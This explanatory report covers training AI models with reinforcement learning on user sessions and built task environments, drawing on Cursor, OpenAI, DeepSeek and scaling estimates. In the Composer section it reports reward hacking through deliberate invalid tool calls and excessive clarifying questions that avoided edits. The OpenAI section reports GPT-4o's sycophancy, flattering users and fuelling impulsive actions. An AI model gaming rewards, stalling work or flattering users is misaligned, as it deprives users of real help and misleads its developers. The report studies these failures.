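Silver and Sutton suggest that human goals could guide how an agent selects and combines these signals, so that a little guidance directs a lot of experience. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that they don't explain how this would work. Someone has to decide which observations count as rewards and which signal takes priority when two conflict, and the agent may exploit those choices. Cursor and OpenAI have both run into these problems.

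### What a session lacks

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a login bug in a company's private code. The agent edits three files, the programmer asks for a change, and the session ends. To use this session like a built task, the model's developer would have to restore the starting point and let the model try again, perhaps 64 times. The old version of the code may still exist, but the company's databases and outside services have changed.

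Even a perfect copy of the computer would leave out the programmer, who wrote the second message in response to the agent's first attempt. If the agent takes a different approach in a new attempt, that message may make no sense.

A single attempt is also useless for GRPO, which works by comparing several attempts at the same task. Other algorithms can learn by comparing different sessions, but then a high score may only mean that the user had an easy problem.

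The session also needs a score. The programmer may have closed the window because the repair worked or because they gave up on it, and users seldom record which. Users who do leave ratings may not be typical.

Users' approval may also become less informative as agents take on more work. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) describes verification as becoming the biggest bottleneck in AI-powered software development. If a programmer accepts code without having time to check it, the acceptance is weak evidence that the code works.

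Old session records are less useful for reinforcement learning than fresh ones, even if a company has years of them. Earlier models produced most of those records, and the training works best on the current model's own attempts because it adjusts how likely that model is to repeat its actions.

Finally, failures in a product affect real people. A task with a 5% pass rate can be valuable in a built environment, where 19 failures in 20 attempts use only computing power. A product that failed that often would soon lose most of its users and the training data they provide.

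### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor avoided several of these problems by starting with very short actions. Its Tab feature proposes an edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key, so nearly every suggestion is accepted or rejected immediately.

The aim was to show fewer bad suggestions. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that a rival product, GitHub Copilot, used a small separate model to decide whether a suggestion was worth showing. Cursor instead trained the model that writes the suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

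$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept. The model therefore learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient, a method that doesn't require several attempts at the same problem:

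$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model assigned to that action. The update makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. It averages over a huge number of different situations instead of repeated attempts at one task.

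The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the model that Cursor is updating, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new responses. Jackson and colleagues report that this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical earlier acceptance rate of 30%.

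| For the same requests | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That makes the product less distracting, but it is only weak evidence that the model learned to write code it couldn't write before.

Even recording whether a user accepted a suggestion requires an arbitrary rule. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of the method, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 11 seconds reading a good suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it. Random errors would average out over many users, but long suggestions take longer to read, so this rule could train the model to avoid them.

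### Training on live agent sessions

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that built coding environments had worked very well, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs the agent. Training on live sessions avoids simulating either.

Each cycle takes about five hours:

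1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model.
2. It converts their responses into rewards and updates the weights.
3. It runs the new version on its test suites to look for serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may itself have made users less dissatisfied.

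The gains are modest, though small changes can matter in a product with so many users. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the number of cycles that produced the improvement, so the method is hard to compare with training in built environments.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

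Another flaw was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward didn't discourage asking too often. The share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

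Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a built environment gets a higher score, whereas in live training, users who need working code will object. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is very hard to meet, because users can object only to faults they notice. Cursor discovered the excess of questions through its own monitoring.

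Longer tasks will change user feedback. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but someone who leaves an agent working in the background may return only every few hours. Cursor expects this feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished job instead of one edit. However, each judgment will still cover thousands of decisions.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

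On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had introduced an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

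Some invented numbers show how an extra reward can reverse a model's preference. Suppose the main reward gives an honest correction 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.8, while 60% of users approve of the correction and 90% approve of the flattery. If the approval rate has weight $\lambda$, the totals are

$$1.0 + 0.6\lambda \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 + 0.9\lambda$$

The flattering answer wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.67. Below that weight, approval can help choose between equally good answers without outweighing accuracy.

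OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of the sycophantic model. Automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the testers' doubts.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval, a test that measures approval will tend to show an improvement. Cursor is vulnerable to a milder version of this problem, since its A/B test also measured how users responded to edits. But Cursor also runs separate test suites, and people usually notice broken code sooner than bad personal advice.

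User ratings may have been only part of the problem in this case. OpenAI also suspected changes to the model's use of memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. It still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong. A developer can investigate the complaint and build a task around the failure, without rewarding the model directly for approval.

### Turning sessions into tasks

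In December 2025, the instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2's search and coding tasks did not come from real user interactions. By September 2026, DeepSeek-AI had added sessions volunteered by employees and outside partners to its pipelines, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes.

Employees and partners use the latest model in their ordinary work and can send back records and feedback. DeepSeek-AI uses these to learn how the software they use behaves, including its input and output formats and the limits on each action. It then builds mock tools that imitate both common office applications and more specialized business systems.

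DeepSeek-AI also collects employees' complaints and examples of failure. It reconstructs the tools, the pattern of the conversation and the conditions that led to each failure, so that it can train a model on the same difficulty.

Suppose an agent changes the wrong customer's contract because two customers have similar names, and an employee reports it. A pipeline could create a mock contract system with invented customers, including two with similar names, and a grader that checks which contract changed. The model could then attempt the task 64 times without changing a real contract.

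For coding, DeepSeek-AI selects sessions with very complex tasks or poor results and removes duplicates. An agent can choose a turn in a session as the starting point for a new task, which then goes through the construction and inspection steps described earlier.

A session supplies only part of what such a task requires:

| Part of the task | What the session can supply | What the developer still has to make |
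|---|---|---|
| Environment | Examples of calls to a tool and its replies | A mock that also responds correctly to other calls |
| Instruction | The user's request and later messages | Replies that suit a different attempt |
| Grader | A complaint, a correction or the user's final version | A check that accepts any correct result |
| Difficulty | One success or failure | Enough attempts to estimate a pass rate |

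A task with several turns still needs a simulated user, and people are difficult to simulate. The mock may also respond incorrectly to actions that don't appear in any session. But the developer starts with evidence that somebody needed the work done and that it was difficult for a model, which a task invented by a model doesn't provide.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* doesn't separate the benefit of these tasks from the benefit of tasks built on public code. Real users also don't seem essential for building a strong coding agent, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

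Cursor's later models provide better evidence on whether usage data can replace environments, because few developers have more records of programmers working with agents. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found that the model was getting most of its problems right, so the company selected and created harder tasks throughout the run. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

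Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI division, using data that included trillions of tokens of Cursor usage. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, these records show how developers work and how agents interact with software. Yet for reinforcement learning, Cursor designed many new problems to be hard enough that even leading models failed them. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents built and tested the environments. Some would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

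The usage records supplied many examples of programmers and agents at work, while the built environments supplied problems that models couldn't yet solve and a way to check whether a solution worked. A record of a failed session can help identify a hard problem, but a model can't learn the solution from it if nobody found one.

The announcement of the next model, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), puts even more emphasis on built tasks and generated data. It describes data written by models, demonstrations regenerated with Grok 4.5, and reinforcement learning in environments for work such as web development and computer-aided design, but doesn't mention usage data. This is only weak evidence that fresh usage records mattered less, because a launch announcement may leave things out and Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5.

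Usage data is mainly useful for building environments. It is a direct alternative to them when the user's reaction is itself the goal, as with the timing of a suggestion or the tone of a reply. For difficult work with a checkable result, developers learn more from tasks they can reset, repeat and grade than from usage data.

### Who may use the data, and who has it

A company may not have permission to train on every session it stores. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train new models on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it. Existing users had to choose, but the permission switch was on by default. For those who agreed, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years. The change didn't cover business plans or companies using the API.

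Barber and Denain found that demand for environments was growing quickly in enterprise work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. If business contracts rule out training on customer data, developers will have too few examples of this work, because consumer sessions contain little of it. They will then have to reach agreements with companies or build copies of the software.

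Consent is also complicated because a session can contain other people's information. An employee may volunteer a conversation that includes a customer's emails or an employer's source code. Developers can reduce the need to train on the original records by building a mock with invented ones, but they still have to read the originals to do so.

Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company. The price was $60 billion, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. SpaceX paid for a product, a staff and a stream of users as well as past records, so the price doesn't show what the data alone was worth.

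Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem shortly before the purchase closed, while the company was developing a personal agent called Grok Bot. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports the investigation that followed. The case shows that a developer needs to know where its records came from and what the people who supplied them agreed to, although an investigation alone doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

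Having many users helps most with direct online learning, because small improvements are hard to detect in noisy feedback. A developer needs about 370,000 suggestions from each version of a model to tell an acceptance rate of 30.0% from one of 30.3% with reasonable confidence. If Tab showed a suggestion for one request in ten, it would collect enough for both versions in about 27 minutes. A product with a ten-thousandth of the traffic would need about six months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

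The number of sessions matters less when a developer rebuilds them as tasks, because one well-documented failure can lead to several tasks and the model can attempt each many times. DeepSeek-AI's pipeline relies on volunteers among its staff and partners rather than its whole public user base. A smaller company could do the same, but it would learn mostly about the work its own volunteers do.

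## Is the supply of good tasks limited?

Developers can get more training tasks from public code, session records and models that write tasks. Whether these sources supply enough depends on how many tasks, and what kinds, a much larger training run would need.

### How many tasks would a larger run need?

In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues estimated this from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. The reinforcement learning used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and a run with 1,000 times as much compute would use about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They rounded this to the 10,000 years mentioned earlier because they trust only the order of magnitude.

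They compare the total with the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game Grand Theft Auto V, each also around 10,000 years. But a year of nonstop work has 8,760 hours and a normal working year has about 2,000, so 6,000 nonstop years is about 26,000 working years.

If every task takes a person eight hours, the run needs

$$\frac{6{,}000 \times 8{,}760}{8} \approx 6.6 \text{ million tasks}$$

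At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, about 6.5 million tasks would cost between $1.3 billion and $13 billion. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, so a large developer could afford the lower figure but would struggle with the higher one.

The number of tasks, $N$, depends on how a developer uses them:

$$N = \frac{C}{G \times E \times c}$$

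Here $C$ is the total compute, $G$ is the number of attempts in a group, $E$ is the number of times training returns to each task, and $c$ is the compute used by one attempt, which grows with the length of the task. Barnett and colleagues assume that $G$ and $E$ are the same as for DeepSeek-R1, and that $c$ grows in proportion to the time a person would need for the task.

If training reused each task ten times as often, 660,000 tasks would be enough and would cost $130 million to $1.3 billion. Tan and colleagues found that 25 repetitions worked about as well as new problems, which makes this plausible for mathematics. It is less certain for agents, since the one office-task run described earlier gained nothing from a second pass.

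Automated pipelines have already produced collections of about 800,000 software tasks, an eighth of the 6.6 million, although many of those tasks probably take a person much less than eight hours. An overall shortage of tasks therefore seems unlikely.

### Plenty of tasks, fewer worlds

He and colleagues go further and call synthetic data for agents "effectively unbounded in supply". They argue that a developer's problem is now where to spend the budget rather than how much data to collect. Their costs support this. At $0.18 per generated task, 6.6 million tasks would cost about $1.2 million. Building a separate environment for every task would cost about $78 million, even at $11.80 each, the highest full cost they measured.

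But a large number of environments can still lack variety. Their 128 software environments came from only 11 repositories. New worlds helped most, and they are the hardest thing to generate.

Synthetic tasks may also need to be mixed with real ones. If the critical ratio described earlier, about 3.4 synthetic tasks per real one, held for the larger run, 1.5 million of its 6.6 million tasks would have to be real, and these would cost $300 million to $3 billion. This is only a rough illustration, because the ratio comes from small mathematics experiments. DeepSeek-AI's results with V4.1-Flash also suggest that good synthetic tasks can improve a model considerably.

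There are plenty of real workplaces to copy, but many are private and some are too small to be worth copying. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily learn it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and has many other small tasks like this one, so building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved.

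### Goals that a grader can check

The tasks that are easiest to grade aren't necessarily the ones a developer needs most. One person told Barber and Denain that demand for mathematics tasks "might be shrinking", and a founder said they are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities.

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was very confident about progress on work that a program can verify. He was less sure about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery or writing a novel. He still expects models to become capable of such work, because Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to other work.

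Ryan Greenblatt's experience with coding agents supports part of that doubt. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), he reports that models have poor judgment in many domains, especially those where reinforcement learning is difficult, and that their judgment is improving much more slowly than their general ability as agents.

Greenblatt also separates work that a model can check from work that only a developer can check, for example with a hidden answer. For the first kind, the model can write tests and fix its mistakes until the tests pass. Greenblatt thinks the gap in performance between these two kinds of work is much larger than the gap between the second kind and work that is hard for anyone to check. If so, a hidden grader makes a task usable for training but doesn't give the model the advantage it has in much of software, where it can test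 its own work as it goes.

### Expert attention

Checking each of the 6.6 million tasks for one hour would take experts about 3,300 working years, or 26,000 if they had to solve each eight-hour task to check it. Mercor's network alone has enough people in principle, so the bottleneck is still management and quality control.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would pay for ten million tasks at $100 each, roughly the price of an hour of a software engineer's time, or for 100,000 tasks at $10,000 each. Greenblatt expects builders to produce similar tasks in batches, which would justify a lot of expert work on each batch because that work is spread over many tasks. But tasks from one batch resemble each other, so a model may learn less from the last than from the first.

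### Tasks harder than people can do

A model could also become better at some kinds of work than the people who set its tasks. This matters little when the grader doesn't need to know how to do the work. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, even if no engineer could have written that code. In a two-player game, an equally strong opponent keeps the task suitably difficult, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in an essay on learning efficiency for the Dwarkesh Podcast.

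Existing software also provides tasks far larger than one person could do. Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, and in one project they matched or beat a commercial program in some respects. So software can still supply tasks beyond the current models' abilities, at least when quality means passing tests or improving a measurement.

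The problem is more serious for work that experts have to judge. If a model proposes a better research plan than its graders could devise, they may mark it down because it is unfamiliar. Spending more on ordinary experts doesn't help, and waiting to see whether the plan works could take years.

### The compute that long tasks use

Long tasks use a lot of compute for very little feedback. The philosopher Toby Ord develops this argument in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token. A pass-or-fail task with pass rate $p$ provides at most

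$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits for the whole attempt. That is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.14 bits at 2%.

Early reasoning models used around 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received at least 30,000 times less information per token than in pretraining. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt uses a million tokens, which raises that factor to at least three million. The factor grows as developers train models on longer projects.

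Training on a month-long job needn't take a month, because models work faster than people. At 100 tokens per second, a model generates a million tokens in less than three hours. But a job that includes waiting for a laboratory result or a customer's reply can't run much faster than it would in real life unless the developer simulates the wait.

Ord accepts that the figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that partial credit can provide more than one bit of information. Ord also accepts that information varies in value, since knowing whether a repair worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues in the learning-efficiency essay that pretraining text is only indirectly related to doing a job, and that even a page of instructions rarely shows how someone noticed and corrected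 a mistake.

In *How well does RL scale*, Ord looks at results instead of information. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed its score on a mathematics contest rising from about 33% to 66% as reinforcement learning compute increased 100-fold. The score rose from about 20% to 80% when the model had 100 times as much compute to answer the questions. At the slope of the training chart, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about 1,000,000 times as much.

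Low information per token doesn't by itself explain such a shallow slope. If every reinforcement learning token taught the model a fixed fraction of what a pretraining token does, the developer would need more compute to reach any given level of performance, but each doubling of compute would still help as much. The slope becomes shallower only if learning gets less efficient as training continues, which could happen if attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates.

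Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the slope. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, and the chart has few data points. In published experiments with much less compute, one improved training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch AI also thinks training has become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely because tasks are better and more varied. A model that practises too long on a narrow set of tasks learns less from each further attempt, so some of the poor return that Ord found may have come from a shortage of good tasks.

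Amodei said in the interview that when Anthropic trains models with reinforcement learning, performance on a wide variety of tasks rises in a straight line against the logarithm of training time. This is consistent with Ord's estimate, which also uses a straight line. They could disagree about how steep the line is, but Amodei gave no figure.

If long tasks do use this much compute, developers will need fewer of them, and those training on very long tasks may run short of compute before they run short of tasks. A million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half is five to six times as many tokens per hour of human work as 10,000 for a five-minute problem. At that rate, the larger run would have enough compute for only about 1.2 million eight-hour tasks, not 6.6 million.

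### Is training skill by skill a sign of weak learning?

The supply of tasks also depends on how well training on one task carries over to others. Dwarkesh Patel argues that the environment industry is evidence that models generalize poorly, because people don't practice every program they might use before starting a job. In his view, teaching models Excel in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

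One answer is that developers need environments only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the problem of learning. Dwarkesh Patel finds it implausible that a system that lacks a child's ability to learn would discover how to create it. Developers also pay for training in skills an AI researcher hardly needs, such as making PowerPoint slides.

A better answer is that learning a common tool once, during training, is more efficient than learning it again for every customer. Dwarkesh Patel accepts this for browsers and command lines, but argues that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge, which changes from day to day.

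In the interview, Amodei says developers build environments for Slack and Excel to make training broad enough for general skills to emerge, not to cover every skill. He compares this with including many kinds of web page in pretraining text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalized poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by estimating the next price. Amodei agrees that models need far more data than people do, but points out that this is just as true of pretraining, which still produced general abilities.

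Barnett and colleagues make the same comparison. They think reinforcement learning currently produces brittle skills and that training across thousands of varied environments will change this. They don't expect such training to be enough for everything, since a model that can write any program to a specification may still be poor at management and open-ended planning.

Ord is less optimistic that training on some tasks will improve performance on others. DeepMind hoped that practice on one Atari game would help its system with others, but it usually made learning another game harder. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord suggests that reinforcement learning gives models deep skill in the subjects developers choose, but that each attempt yields so little information that other subjects remain mostly unimproved.

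Experiments with language models look better than the Atari results. Training a model on one simulated support desk also improved its work in dozens of unrelated applications, and the gain was more than half as large as the gain in the simulation. That counts against the strongest version of Dwarkesh Patel's argument, in which developers have to teach every skill separately. But it is far from the ability to learn a new job in a few weeks. The comparison with GPT-2 also leaves out a difference in cost, because OpenAI could draw a broader corpus from the existing web, while developers have to build broad environments themselves.

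If Amodei is right, developers need enough variety for models to reach general skills, so demand for more tasks of familiar kinds should eventually fall. Dwarkesh Patel's view implies that the number of tasks needed has almost no limit, because every company and laboratory has its own.

### A one-off gain or a recurring one?

Some of the progress from reinforcement learning came from raising its compute toward the level used in pretraining. When it used only 1% as much compute as pretraining, developers could increase that amount tenfold with almost no effect on the total training cost. The table, based on Ord's reasoning in *How well does RL scale*, shows how a tenfold increase changes the total.

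| Reinforcement learning compute compared with pretraining | Total cost after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

Ord thinks xAI had reached the last row with Grok 4 in July 2025. DeepSeek-AI was closer to the middle row in December 2025, so it still had one fairly cheap increase left. A developer can go from 1% to 100% only once.

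A one-off gain can still be large. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon used to double about every 7 months, but has recently doubled about every 3.5 months. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that even if the faster rate lasted only two years, horizons would end up about ten times longer than at the old rate, equivalent to two extra years of progress at that rate.

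In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt thought the speed-up might have been a single jump when o3 came out. By April 2026, Greenblatt had seen fast growth throughout 2025 and another large jump at the start of 2026, which makes a single jump less likely. But Greenblatt expected further gains in 2026 to come mainly from larger training runs, probably mostly pretraining, and from better scaffolds. We can't tell from time horizons alone how much environments contributed.

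Pretraining provides some evidence that work on data can keep producing gains. An experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast trained small models using combinations of public corpora and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The reduction from data averaged 1.51-fold a year, even though most of the corpora were selections from the same web crawl. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

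The experimenters describe curating one crawl as using up a finite stock, and larger models may benefit less from careful filtering. Developers can make new tasks, by contrast, but tasks lose their value as models improve. Greenblatt also expects advances in making training data to carry over less well than other algorithmic advances to models several years later. Developers therefore have to keep building new tasks to maintain the same rate of progress.

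Some people argued that good environments would produce a sudden jump in progress because earlier training runs had used poor ones. Greenblatt replied in 2025 that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of recent progress. A steady trend consists of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would slow without them. Moving money and staff into environments also takes them away from other work that would have produced some improvement. Greenblatt expected environments to be important for the next year or two, but to sustain the trend rather than beat it.

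According to *METR Time Horizons*, training compute and time horizons have both historically grown three- to fourfold a year. If compute grows 3.5-fold and developers use each task as often as before, the number of eight-hour tasks they need rises from 6.6 million to 23 million in a year. If the tasks also become 3.5 times as long, developers still need only 6.6 million, but each represents 28 hours of work and is harder to design and check. Environments can be a recurring source of progress only if developers keep producing longer tasks whose cost rises more slowly than their length.

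### When models build the environments

Models could keep that cost down by building environments themselves. In 2025, Greenblatt saw no reason to expect a sudden change when models became able to do this, because they would first help people build mediocre environments and then gradually take over more of the work. Greenblatt guessed that a new type of environment takes engineers a few days. To build one mostly alone, a model might therefore need to succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 24 hours, which seemed about three years away.

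Models then improved faster than Greenblatt expected. By March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that public models could complete half of some software tasks that take people between a month and several years. Those tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Environments may be harder to check, since one can run without errors and still train a model to do the wrong thing. Greenblatt is also unsure how much harm it does if many environments are flawed. If it does little, models can already supply most of the environments developers need.

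Some flaws seem to matter a great deal, judging by the earlier examples of the broken guest control, the weak graders and the collapse of some systems that set their own problems. DeepSeek-AI's pipeline, in which other agents inspect and repair each task, is more promising, but the defect rate of its tasks is unknown.

Making tasks cheaper to write helps less if people still have to review them. If a task costs $1,000 to write and needs an hour of expert review at $100, a model that cuts the writing cost to $10 reduces the total from $1,100 to $110. The total falls by a factor of ten even though writing is 100 times cheaper, and review now makes up 91% of it. Another tenfold reduction would require models to do most of the reviewing too, and their judgment is improving more slowly than their ability to write code.
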